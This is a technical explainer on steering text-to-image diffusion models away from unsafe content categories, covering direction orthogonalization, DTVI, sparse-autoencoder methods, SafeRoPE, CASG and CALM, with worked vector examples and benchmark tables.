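Two category directions can overlap because the categories share content. For example, directions for violence and self-harm should both remove blood. Directions can also overlap by accident, as when the unsafe prompts for both categories describe night scenes. Most attempts to make directions more specific remove part of this overlap, and they differ in what they compare each category with.

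### Subtracting one direction from another

Orthogonalization removes from one direction everything that lies along another. If a and b are directions of length 1, the formula is

new b = b − (a·b) × a

The new direction has a dot product of zero with a, so steering along it no longer moves a picture along a.

Suppose the violence direction is (1, 0) and the self-harm direction is (0.6, 0.8), both pointing towards safe content. The first entry rises as blood disappears from the picture, and the second rises as other signs of self-harm disappear. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing violence from the self-harm direction gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Removing self-harm from the violence direction gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

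| Direction | Vector | Movement away from violence | Movement away from self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, original | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Self-harm, original | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Self-harm with violence removed | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Violence with self-harm removed | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |

The usual procedure goes through the categories in order and leaves the first direction unchanged. Starting with violence gives (1, 0) for violence and (0, 0.8) for self-harm, while starting with self-harm gives (0.6, 0.8) for self-harm and (0.64, −0.48) for violence. In either order, the second direction loses 36% of its effect on its own category's content. The loss is the square of the cosine similarity, so it would be 9% at a similarity of 0.3 and 81% at 0.9. With seven categories, the last direction loses everything it shares with the other six.

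This procedure also stops leakage only one way. If violence comes first, steering away from violence still moves the picture 0.6 away from self-harm. To stop leakage both ways, the engineer has to remove each original direction from the other, as in the last two rows of the table. The order then makes no difference, but each direction loses 36% of its effect. Raising the steering strength from 1 to about 1.56 restores the full effect, but makes the shift 25% larger than the original one.

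Whether the loss matters depends on why the directions overlap. If they overlap because both sets of pairs contain night scenes, removing the overlap is an improvement. If they overlap because both sets contain blood, the new self-harm direction no longer removes blood, so a picture of a self-inflicted wound might lose the blade but keep the bleeding. The formula treats both cases the same way. No fixed shift can remove blood from self-harm pictures while leaving it in war pictures, because that requires testing what each picture is about.

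An engineer needs to orthogonalize stored directions only once. Keyword directions would have to be orthogonalized again at every denoising step, because the angles shift, as Xiang and colleagues found.

### Contrasting unsafe categories with one another

The average difference for violence compares violent prompts with safe ones, so it doesn't favor features that only violence has. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) compares the unsafe categories directly, using a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The direction perpendicular to the boundary describes how the two groups differ.

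They train the classifier on encoded unsafe prompts from seven categories, which gives a boundary for each pair of categories. For each category c, they add up the perpendicular directions:

w(c) = sum over the other categories j of [w(c, j) − w(j, c)]

Here w(c, j) points from category j towards category c. The vector w(c) is then rescaled to length 1. It points towards category c and away from the other six kinds of unsafe content.

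The direction that separates one unsafe category from another can differ from the direction that separates it from safe content. Suppose harmless prompts average (0, 0), violent prompts (3, 2) and sexual prompts (3, −2). The first entry is high for both unsafe categories, and the second distinguishes them. The average differences from harmless prompts are (3, 2) and (3, −2), which share the first entry. A classifier trained to distinguish violent from sexual prompts would use only the second entry, giving the direction (0, 1) for violence. Removing that component from an average violent prompt leaves (3, 0), which is equally far from the violent and sexual averages but still far from the harmless one.

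DTVI removes the components for all the categories at once:

new X = X − λ × sum over c of (X·w(c)) × w(c)

X is the encoding of one token, and λ is 1 by default. This formula can subtract too much. With only two categories, the classifier directions are exact opposites, so the formula subtracts the same component twice and turns the violent average (3, 2) into the sexual average (3, −2). The excess shrinks as categories are added, and with seven evenly spread categories the formula subtracts one sixth too much. Tan and colleagues also cap the total change at 10% of the encoded prompt's size, which should prevent large overshoots.

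The classifier step may therefore remove mostly what distinguishes the unsafe categories from one another, and leave much of what makes them all unsafe. Two further steps address what remains, both using average differences. The first shifts the encoded prompt along a global direction, the mean of all the categories' average differences. The second applies CASteer's clipped projection to the denoising network, with a separate direction for each category.

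Tan and colleagues tested the full method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 I2P prompts per category. They used a vision-language model to judge the images and reported a defense success rate, the percentage by which a method reduces the number of unsafe images.

| I2P category | DTVI | Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100.0% | 79.3% |
| Harassment | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| Violence | 89.3% | 75.0% |
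| Self-harm | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Sexual | 94.7% | 84.5% |
| Shocking | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| Illegal activity | 92.9% | 81.5% |
| Average | 88.56% | 76.46% |

DTVI did better in every category, although the two methods were nearly tied on self-harm. The percentages for illegal activity imply that the unmodified model produced fewer than 30 unsafe images in that category, so the 11-point gap is about three images. The overall advantage is more reliable because it appears across many categories.

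The published tests never use the classifier directions on their own, so these results don't establish that those directions are responsible. The intervention on the encoded prompt mixes them with a global direction, and the intervention in the denoising network uses no classifier. In a separate test on three sets of sexual prompts, the average success rate was 54.2% with only the prompt intervention, 77.6% with only the network intervention, and 93.0% with both.

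DTVI distinguishes seven categories of unsafe content but removes all seven from every prompt, including harmless ones, because a system that first has to recognize an unsafe prompt gives no protection when it misses one. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues accept some loss of quality on harmless prompts.

An operator could apply only the violence direction, but would need to clip the projection. In the invented example, plain projection along (0, 1) moves the sexual average from (3, −2) to (3, 0), which changes permitted content and brings it closer to violence. Clipped projection leaves the sexual average unchanged because its dot product with the violence direction is negative. This is an advantage of contrasting unsafe categories, because the average difference (3, 2) has a positive dot product with the sexual average, so even clipped projection along it would change sexual content.

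### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder can separate shared content from specific content more finely. It is a small network trained on the activations of a larger model, whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Each number measures a feature, and the decoder stores one direction for each feature.

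Suppose the decoder has the directions (1, 0) for blood, (0, 1) for darkness and (0.6, 0.8) for horror-film posters. It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) from 3 units of blood and 4 of darkness, or from 5 units of horror-film poster. Training favors the second because it uses one feature instead of two. Researchers hope that a network trained to describe thousands of activations with few features at a time will find features that people can recognize.

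If that works, an operator who wants to block self-harm could look up which features self-harm prompts activate, see that violence prompts also activate the blood feature, and decide whether to include it. An average difference combines all these features in one vector, so the operator can't choose which ones to include.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They used activations from the tenth of its twelve layers and the prompts of I2P. Each token's activation has 768 numbers, and the autoencoder describes it with 3,072 features, of which at most 32 can be active at once:

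features(x) = the 32 largest entries of max(0, E(x − b) + e), with all others set to zero

rebuilt x = D × features(x) + b

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and b and e are learned offsets. To steer, they run a short text describing the concept through the same encoder and add the result to the user's prompt:

new x = x + λ × D × features(concept)

The concept text for nudity is a list of words such as "naked", "nude" and "topless", and for violence it is just "violence, blood". A negative λ moves the prompt away from the concept. Kim and Ghadiyaram set λ to −0.5 on I2P and −0.7 on adversarial prompts, including the violent ones.

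This method cut the share of I2P images in which NudeNet found nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.8. The autoencoder had seen the I2P prompts in training, so the adversarial prompts, which it had not seen, are a fairer test. On those, the unsafe rate fell from 95.7% to 6.0% for MMA-Diffusion and from 98.7% to 2.0% for P4D. Steering added only 0.14 seconds to a generation time of about three seconds, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion added more than five. Kim and Ghadiyaram report that Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting did slightly better than steering on adversarial violence prompts, but with much worse image quality.

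Although separate features make it possible to choose only those specific to a category, Concept Steerers includes every feature that the concept text activates, even those that other categories share. The resulting shift is the same for every prompt. The method is essentially a keyword direction passed through an autoencoder. The word "blood" in the violence text would presumably suppress bloody self-harm and horror scenes too. The main tests for nudity and violence measure only the category being steered away from, so the effect on other categories is unknown. A more selective version would drop the features that the nudity and violence texts have in common.

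SAeUron, a 2025 method by Bartosz Cywinski and Kamil Deja, also uses sparse autoencoders to remove concepts, mainly in models with the older U-Net denoising network. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering* adapted it to the newer diffusion transformers as a baseline. On FLUX.1 Dev, the share of unsafe images fell from 24.7% to 21.0%, but the share of prompts that gave at least one unsafe image in ten attempts rose from 54.0% to 57.3%. The same thing happened on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is weak evidence against SAeUron, because the people who adapted it were testing a competing method.

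### Features that transfer to a new category

That competing method is SafeDIG, which *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* introduced in May 2026. It aims to reuse safety features when an operator needs to block a new category and has few examples of it. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on safe-minus-unsafe activation differences from six of the seven I2P categories and held out sexual content as the new category.

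SafeDIG adapts an autoencoder to sexual content by freezing the encoder, which keeps the features the same, and retraining only the decoder. This takes as few as 64 cached activations from the new category, mixed with some from the original six so that the decoder keeps what it has learned. During generation, SafeDIG either blends each activation with its rebuilt version or pushes it away from the features marked as harmful. A scoring formula selects the operation and the layer before training begins.

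The researchers compared the text encoder in FLUX.1 Dev, a middle block where the model starts to combine text with the unfinished image, and a late block close to the final rendering. The table gives the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged before and after the researchers retrained the decoder.

| Where SafeDIG steers | Sexual prompts, before | Sexual prompts, after | All seven categories, before | All seven categories, after |
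|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.5% | – | 24.7% | – |
| Text encoder | 13.9% | 12.9% | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| Middle block | 16.2% | 11.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Late block | 15.9% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 24.4% |

Transfer worked best in the middle block, where retraining lowered the unsafe rate on sexual prompts by more than a quarter. In the late block, retraining improved results on sexual prompts slightly but removed most of the protection for the other categories. The pattern was the same when violence was the new category, though the late block did even worse.

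The full method, which also uses the scoring formula, reduced the unsafe rate on sexual prompts from 16.5% to 8.0%, a drop of 52%. The drop over all seven categories was 53%, so the new category was about as well protected as the others. The unsafe rate fell least for hate prompts, by 32%.

Successful transfer implies that the categories share features. The encoder learned its features from violence, hate, self-harm and three other categories, so retraining the decoder could hardly have helped unless some of those features also respond to sexual content. Results from the middle block also suggest shared features. After the researchers adapted that block's decoder to sexual content, the overall rate fell by 5.3 points and the rate on sexual prompts by only 4.4, so the other six categories must have improved more on average.

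An operator who wants to block sexual content but permit violence needs features that don't transfer between categories. The features that transfer best are shared by several categories, so suppressing them to block sexual content is likely to suppress violence too. In the researchers' plots, activations from different categories form the clearest groups in the text encoder and have largely mixed by the late layers, so the text encoder seems a good place to look for category-specific features.

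Three things weaken the evidence for shared features. Many I2P prompts have several labels, so unless the researchers removed the overlaps, some sexual prompts were also in the training categories. The Q16 and NudeNet results don't show whether a picture became less sexual or just less disturbing. And with the middle block alone, the share of sexual prompts that produced at least one unsafe image out of ten fell only from 44.6% to 43.4%, compared with 30.3% for the full method.

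### Choosing attention heads for each risk

One can also steer only the parts of the network that respond to a given category. A transformer contains many attention heads, which control how much information passes between tokens. Each head gives every token a "query" and a "key", both lists of numbers, and tokens exchange more information when the query of one matches the key of the other. FLUX.1 has more than 1,000 heads, and different heads tend to respond to different things.

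Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRoPE*, look for the heads that respond to one concept at a time, such as nudity or blood. For each head, they collect the queries and keys of unsafe words and find the few directions that account for most of what these have in common. They then give any new query or key q a risk score:

risk score = (length of the part of q along the unsafe directions)² / (length of q)²

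If q is (3, 4) and the only unsafe direction is (1, 0), the score is 9/25, or 0.36. A head counts as safety-critical for the concept if the share of prompts scoring above 0.7 is at least 50 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones.

In these heads, SafeRoPE rotates the unsafe part of each query and key and leaves the rest unchanged. The angle grows with the risk score, so tokens with low scores hardly change. FLUX.1 already rotates queries and keys to encode each token's position, and a rotation has the advantage of preserving their length. Yang and colleagues train the rotations to change the model's output as much as possible on unsafe prompts and as little as possible on everyday captions.

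They also tried random rotations as a control. The table gives unsafe rates on FLUX.1-dev. They used NudeNet to detect nudity and CLIP to detect the other concepts, based on how closely each image matched a phrase naming the concept.

| Concept | No steering | Random rotations | SafeRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, I2P prompts | 10.3% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Nudity, adversarial prompts | 38.8% | 35.2% | 15.4% |
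| Blood | 68.1% | 26.0% | 15.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 76.7% | 24.6% | 19.2% |
| Pikachu | 62.4% | 26.4% | 13.3% |

On adversarial nudity prompts, random rotations reduced unsafe output only a little and the learned ones reduced it a lot, so the training clearly matters there. For blood, however, random rotations achieved 80% of SafeRoPE's reduction with little effect on everyday captions, which suggests that almost any disturbance of these heads stops the model from generating bloody scenes. A low unsafe rate for blood is therefore poor evidence that the rotations are specific to blood.

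Selecting heads doesn't ensure specificity either. Yang and colleagues compare each concept only with safe prompts, not with other unsafe concepts, so the same head could be safety-critical for both nudity and blood. They state that rotations learned for one concept also work on others, which would be leakage if an operator permits those other concepts. But their published figures cover only transfer between two versions of FLUX.1. An engineer could make the selection stricter by rejecting any head that gives high risk scores to another unsafe category.

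### Contrasting a category with neutral content

A direction can also overlap with harmless content. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, give the example of a pornography direction that partly overlaps with the directions for "woman" and "man". Removing all of it would damage ordinary videos of people. They start from the average difference over only five safe-unsafe pairs, pointing towards unsafe content, and then refine it:

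1. They measure how the five differences vary around their average.
2. They measure how activations vary across neutral prompts, such as prompts about dogs and trees.
3. They subtract a multiple of the second measurement from the first, and keep the few directions with the most remaining variation.
4. They project the average difference onto those directions.

The method is meant to keep what varies with the unsafe concept and discard what varies in ordinary content. However, its first step measures only how the pairs differ from one another, which can make the direction worse. In the earlier invented example of averaging, the three differences were (3, −1), (4, 1) and (2, 0), and their average, (3, 0), was a perfect violence direction. Subtracting that average leaves (0, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which vary most along the diagonal. If the method keeps only that diagonal, the direction becomes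 (1.5, 1.5), which includes the second entry even though it had nothing to do with violence.

Neutral prompts that vary widely in the second entry can correct this, because subtracting their variation tilts the result back towards the first. In the example, the sum of squares for the second entry is 2, and subtracting 10 from it gives a direction of (2.97, 0.29). The choice of neutral prompts therefore matters a lot, probably more than the number of directions kept.

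Facchiano and colleagues build the refined direction into the model's weights as an unclipped projection, so it applies to every request. They report that unsafe videos fell by an average of 36.3% and 58.2% in tests with the video generators Open-Sora and ZeroScopeT2V.

The same refinement would also work on activations, and its neutral set seems the most useful part for separating categories. An engineer who wants to suppress sexual content but permit violence could add violent prompts to the neutral ones about dogs and trees. The calculation would then discard directions along which violent scenes vary, as it already does for ordinary scenes. As with orthogonalization, the sexual-content direction would lose anything the two categories share.

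## Choosing which category to suppress for a given prompt

An operator with seven category directions first decides which categories to block, a policy that stays the same across prompts. The operator then decides which of the blocked categories to steer away from for each prompt. For example, if a site blocks both sexual content and violence, steering a prompt for a street fight away from nudity gains little and may damage the image.

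### Ways to choose

Poppi and colleagues write the choice as a set of weights, one for each category direction v(c):

new h = h + α × sum over the active categories c of w(c) × v(c)

The methods in use differ in where the weights come from.

| Rule | What determines the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Only the number of active categories | Dilutes the relevant direction |
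| Operator's weights | The operator's policy | Every prompt gets the same mixture |
| Label given in advance | Someone who has already categorized the prompt | New prompts have no labels |
| Classifier | A model that reads the prompt before generation | It can misread the prompt and never sees the picture |
| Choice during generation | The unfinished picture at each denoising step | Can require much more computation |

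Suppose six categories are active and the steering strength is 6. Equal weights apply each direction at a strength of 1, so a violent prompt gets one unit of the violence direction and five units of directions for other categories. Labeling the prompt correctly applies only the violence direction, at a strength of 6.

Weights set by the operator are the natural way to express a policy. A medical site could give hate a weight of 1 and sexual content a weight of 0. But these weights don't depend on the prompt, so the site would steer every anatomy drawing away from hate at full strength. An operator who blocks five categories would also get the same dilution as with equal weights. Poppi and colleagues allow for such weights but don't test them.

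### Equal weights compared with true labels

Poppi and colleagues compared three versions of their method on Flux1-Schnell: one global direction, equally weighted category directions, and directions chosen using the labels in the I2P benchmark. Their directions came from SafeSteerDataset, so they had to match I2P's categories to that dataset's categories. For example, they used the violence direction for self-harm prompts and the humiliation direction for harassment prompts.

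The label-based version generally had the lowest unsafe rate at similar CLIP scores, and the equal-weight version fell between it and the global direction. The pattern was similar for directions from all three language models. Poppi and colleagues present the results as charts without printed numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

Weighting the categories equally would hardly differ much from using the global direction, because the global direction is an average of the category directions, weighted by the number of pairs in each. Translating the directions to another model adds another difference, because it rescales each category direction separately.

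The advantage of the label-based version is more informative, but no deployed system has those labels for its users' prompts. The result is best read as an estimate of what a very good classifier could achieve with these directions. That estimate may be off because I2P's labels reflect how researchers found the prompts and don't always describe what the prompts depict.

Poppi and colleagues also conclude that category directions give more selective control. Their test doesn't establish this, because it measures only the total rate of unsafe content and counts every category as unsafe. A violence direction that also removed all nudity would score better on this test than one that removed only violence.

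The CLIP scores don't fill this gap. They come from harmless captions, which have no unsafe label, and the paper doesn't explain which direction the label-based version applied to them.

### Choosing again at every denoising step

Xiang and colleagues designed Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG, a different method from Kil and colleagues' ASCG) after their experiments on conflicts between categories. It needs no labels. It can be added to either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, where it selects one category to suppress and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

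With Safe Latent Diffusion, CASG repeats three operations at every denoising step:

1. It computes a keyword direction for each category, called the category's guidance, which points towards that kind of content.
2. It calculates the prompt's guidance in the same way and measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's guidance and each category's.
3. It runs Safe Latent Diffusion with only the keywords of the category that has the highest cosine.

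Here is an invented example with two-dimensional guidance. The prompt's guidance is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Category | Guidance | Dot product with (3, 4) | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | (4, 3) | 24 | 25 | 0.96 |
| Violence | (0, 2) | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Hate | (4, −3) | 0 | 25 | 0 |

CASG steers away from only sexual content at this step, although the cosine for violence is also high. Suppose that several steps later the prompt's guidance has become (0, 5), while the guidance for each category is unchanged. The cosines are now 0.6 for sexual content, 1 for violence and −0.6 for hate, so CASG steers away from violence instead.

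The version for SAFREE works on the encoded prompt p. Each category has its own subspace, built from its keywords, and P(c) is the projection onto it. CASG calculates what remains of the prompt after removing each subspace in turn:

residual(c) = (I − P(c)) p

It selects the category with the shortest residual, since a short residual means that much of the prompt lay inside that category's subspace. The calculation doesn't use the unfinished picture, so the choice stays the same throughout generation. Only the version for Safe Latent Diffusion therefore has the advantage of adapting to the picture.

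The residual rule also favors categories with more keywords, because a larger subspace tends to contain more of any prompt. Suppose the encoded prompt is (4, 3, 3). Sexual content has one keyword, (1, 0, 0), and violence has two, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Removing the sexual subspace leaves (0, 3, 3), with length 4.24, and removing the violence subspace leaves (4, 0, 0), with length 4. CASG picks violence because it leaves the smaller residual, even though the sexual keyword is the closest single match.

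### What CASG gains

Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four sets of unsafe prompts. The table gives the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
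| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% |

CASG improved both methods on every set, with little change in image quality on everyday captions. The gains varied widely, however. The share of Safe Latent Diffusion's remaining unsafe images that CASG removed ranged from a fifth on I2P to more than half on T2VSafetyBench.

Results by category help explain the difference. On I2P, adding CASG to Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the unsafe rate by the following proportions. The rates without CASG are calculated from the published figures.

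| I2P category | Without CASG | With CASG | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 15.7% | 6.1% | 61% |
| Illegal activity | 9.4% | 6.9% | 27% |
| Self-harm | 7.9% | 6.4% | 19% |
| Hate | 13.0% | 10.8% | 17% |
| Violence | 19.6% | 16.8% | 14% |
| Shocking images | 17.6% | 15.2% | 14% |
| Harassment | 10.2% | 10.1% | 1% |

Protection against sexual content improved by almost ten percentage points, while no other category improved by more than three. This fits the earlier finding that combining all the keywords weakens protection against sexual content far more than protection against violence. T2VSafetyBench has separate categories for pornography and borderline pornography, which gives CASG more opportunity to correct that weakness.

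The gain also depends on the wording of the keywords. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the default keywords with synonyms, the unsafe rate of plain Safe Latent Diffusion on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, and adding CASG lowered it to 10.6%. The synonyms alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement that CASG made with the default list, with no extra computation per image. With a list of more abstract keywords, CASG reduced the rate from 26.9% to 18.9%, so it can't fully make up for a poor list.

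An independent test was much less favorable to the SAFREE version. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Ring-a-Bell's adversarial nudity prompts. CASG reduced Safe Latent Diffusion's unsafe rate from 64.6% to 48.1% but raised SAFREE's from 27.8% to 72.2%. The unmodified model's rate was 79.7%, so CASG removed most of SAFREE's protection.

The increase would be explained if CASG often selected the wrong category, and the bias towards longer keyword lists could cause such errors. Park and colleagues don't report which categories CASG selected, and they were testing a competing method. Still, the increase amounts to 35 more unsafe images out of 79, which is too large to attribute to chance.

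The versions also differ in how much time they add. On an H100 graphics processor, Safe Latent Diffusion took 4.0 seconds per image, and adding CASG with seven categories raised this to 10.3 seconds, or about one second more per category. Adding CASG to SAFREE raised the time only from 3.9 to 3.98 seconds.

### Letting a language model choose

A language model can instead read the prompt once and name its category, which takes less computation. Xiang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and with QwenGuard, a content moderation model, and then ran Safe Latent Diffusion with the keywords for the named category.

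| What chooses the keywords | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all keywords together) | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.6% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
| QwenGuard | 14.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% |
| CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

CASG did best on all three sets. Xiang and colleagues say this is because language models misclassify mixed or ambiguous prompts, and because a choice made at the start can't adapt as the image forms. Their results don't show how much each problem contributes. Testing a version of CASG that chose a category at an early step and kept it would have shown this.

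On T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o achieved more than four fifths of CASG's improvement, so most of the benefit came from picking one category rather than from revising the choice. On Unsafe Diffusion, choosing a category with either language model worked less well than using all the keywords together. That benchmark includes political content, which fits none of the seven categories, so a classifier has to put some prompts in the wrong category or in none. The comparison tests only these two classifiers. GPT-4o is an old model as of December 2026, and a current one might make fewer mistakes.

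### Prompts that belong to two categories

CASG steers away from one category at a time, which is a weakness when a prompt is both violent and sexual. In the invented example, violence had a cosine of 0.80, but CASG didn't steer away from it until violence had a higher cosine than sexual content. By then, the picture's composition may already have formed. If sexual content had kept the higher cosine throughout, CASG would never have steered away from violence.

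Xiang and colleagues don't report a separate test on such prompts, but their single-category measurements allow a rough estimate. Suppose that one prompt had the unsafe rates they found for sexual prompts and for violence prompts, and that nudity and violence appeared independently of each other. The share of images containing at least one of them would then be:

| Keywords steered away from | Images with nudity or violence |
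|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Violence | 62% |
| All seven categories | 56% |
| Sexual content | 29% |

For a mixed prompt, suppressing only sexual content would work much better than combining all the keywords, mainly because the sexual keywords also suppressed a lot of violence. Suppressing only violence would work slightly worse than combining them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which category CASG chooses, and it chooses by similarity to the prompt, not by which choice would leave the least unsafe content. Real images would differ from this estimate because nudity and violence aren't independent and CASG can switch between the two categories.

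Some categories often overlap. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, 558 prompts labeled as bloody violence have at least one other label, often terrifying content. Suppressing only one of those two may be enough, because both involve blood and injury. Copyright infringement and illegal activity overlap with other categories less often. Prompts are difficult when they combine categories with little visual content in common, such as nudity and hate symbols.

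Park and colleagues designed their own method, CALM, to handle several categories at once. For each of the seven I2P categories, it uses 30 unsafe words or phrases, each matched with a harmless one, such as "noose" with "cord". It chooses categories as follows:

1. For each pair, it subtracts the prompt's cosine similarity to the harmless phrase from its similarity to the unsafe phrase. A positive difference means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe phrase.
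2. It combines the 30 differences for each category into one score.
3. It keeps up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves generation unchanged.

CALM then moves each affected token by the smallest amount that puts it on the safe side for every selected category. This avoids the dilution from averaging, because each token has to satisfy each category's limit separately. CALM also corrects the noise estimate during the first 30% of denoising steps, using weights based on the category scores.

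Those weights, which CALM uses for the noise correction, are nearly equal across the selected categories. CALM calculates them by raising e to the power of each category's score and dividing by the sum of these values. For example, scores of 0.10 and 0.02 give weights of 52% and 48%, although one score is five times the other.

The scoring rule can also miss a prompt that matches only one phrase. The rule, which Park and colleagues call a smooth maximum, behaves more like an average at their setting. If one pair gives a difference of 0.2 and the other 29 each give −0.05, the category's score is about −0.02, and CALM ignores the category.

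On 379 I2P prompts, some of which involve several categories, CALM reduced the average unsafe rate across the seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%, the lowest of the methods compared. A vision-language judge checked each image for every category separately. With a different judge, CALM's lead over the next best method was very small. The judges counted weak or ambiguous evidence as unsafe, which probably raised all the rates.

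Park and colleagues conclude that selecting several categories works better than selecting one, because CALM left 7.6% of images unsafe on Ring-a-Bell, compared with 48.1% for CASG with Safe Latent Diffusion. But the Ring-a-Bell prompts target nudity, so the result doesn't show how well either method handles prompts that mix categories. CALM also differs from CASG in many other ways, so limiting CALM to one category would have been a fairer test. They did raise its limit from three categories to seven, and the unsafe rate stayed at 6.7% with 30 prompts per trial. At least in that small sample, choosing fewer categories made no measurable difference to safety when the method didn't average them together.

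### Permitted categories

A rule that always selects a category can suppress content that the operator permits. Suppose a news archive blocks sexual content and hate but permits violence. If it deletes violence from CASG's list, CASG will still steer a war photograph away from sexual content or hate, whichever has the higher cosine. The keywords for both categories substantially reduced violence in the conflict experiments, so CASG could still suppress the violence that the archive permits.

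The archive could instead keep violence on the list and switch steering off whenever violence scores highest. The war photograph would then be left intact, but so would any nudity in a mainly violent picture. A better rule would test each prohibited category separately and steer away only from those that score above a threshold. CALM does this by requiring a positive score, and SHIFT does it with separate gates, but neither paper reports a test in which some categories are permitted.

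### What providers let customers set

The company that deploys a model usually sets the policy, within limits fixed by the provider. Several large providers offer settings for each category, but their documentation describes using classifiers to block content rather than steering the model.

Google's *Safety settings* page for the Gemini API lists harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, along with attempts to bypass the filters. Developers choose a threshold for each. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, while protections against harms such as child endangerment are always on. If a filter blocks a request, the developer gets an error instead of content.

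According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a group of classifiers runs alongside the main models, including image generators, and grades violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at four levels of severity. By default, Microsoft filters from low severity upward for image models in one type of deployment, and from medium upward for text models. When content exceeds the threshold, Microsoft returns an error that names the category.

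Amazon Web Services has a similar system for text and images, called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Customers can set a separate filter strength for each category (*Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). The image categories include hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct (*Block harmful images with content filters*). OpenAI offers less control over its GPT image models, which have a single moderation setting that can be "auto" or the less restrictive "low".

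| Provider | Separate settings by category | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Probability that content is unsafe |
| Microsoft | Yes | Severity |
| AWS | Yes | Confidence that content is harmful |
| OpenAI | No, for image generation | One overall level of filtering |

The difference between probability and severity affects what a strict setting blocks. A mild scene that is obviously violent can have a higher probability score than an ambiguous scene of serious injury. Google warns developers about this and advises them to test their thresholds. Neither probability nor severity corresponds to steering strength.

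Customers of these services can't add category directions, because that requires access to the model's activations. An operator who runs an open-weight model could combine the two approaches by using a moderation classifier to choose directions. AWS gives the example of a statement rated high for hate, medium for violence and low for insults. For a mixed prompt, ratings like these could be used to weight each category's direction separately, whereas CASG chooses only one category.

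## What happens to harmless requests

Steering's mistakes can be harder to notice than a prompt filter's. A filter that wrongly blocks a request returns an error message or a black square, while steering almost always returns a picture, which can look like the generator's normal output. A teacher who asks for Botticelli's Venus will notice if she is wearing a dress, but a student who asks for a field hospital in 1916 and gets clean bandages and tidy beds may not notice that anything is missing.

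*SPOT* (2026) reports visible over-blocking by two prompt filters, LatentGuard and GuardT2I, which often returned black images for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Hidden over-blocking can even raise a method's safety score, because suppressing nudity in art can count as a success, although a museum would consider it a failure. Xiang and colleagues illustrate sexual content with a prompt for "classical oil paintings of naked and voluptuous female bodies", and count a method as successful if it covers the bodies. Tan and colleagues worry that "a woman, renaissance style, art" may still imply nudity, and designed the second stage of their method, DTVI, to suppress it.

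Xiang and colleagues argue that changing a picture's content is acceptable when the request is malicious. That is reasonable for pornography, but their benchmark gives the oil paintings the same label as pornography.

### Scores on everyday captions

Most papers check for damage by generating pictures from ordinary captions and reporting the CLIP score, where higher is better, and FID, where lower is better. The table lists these results, with all CLIP scores on a scale of 100. Arrows point from the unsteered generator's score to the steered generator's score. SafeRedir changes only prompts that look unsafe.

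| Method | Generator | Captions | CLIP score | FID | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,000 from COCO | 31.4 → 29.2 | 52.1 | Xiang and colleagues |
| The same with CASG | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,000 from COCO | 31.4 → 29.4 | 52.0 | Xiang and colleagues |
| SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,000 from COCO | 31.4 → 30.5 | 43.8 | Xiang and colleagues |
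| SAFREE with CASG | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,000 from COCO | 31.4 → 30.4 | 46.3 | Xiang and colleagues |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3,000 from COCO | 31.3 → 29.3 | 24.9 | Tan and colleagues |
| DTVI | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3,000 from COCO | 31.3 → 30.7 | 20.5 | Tan and colleagues |
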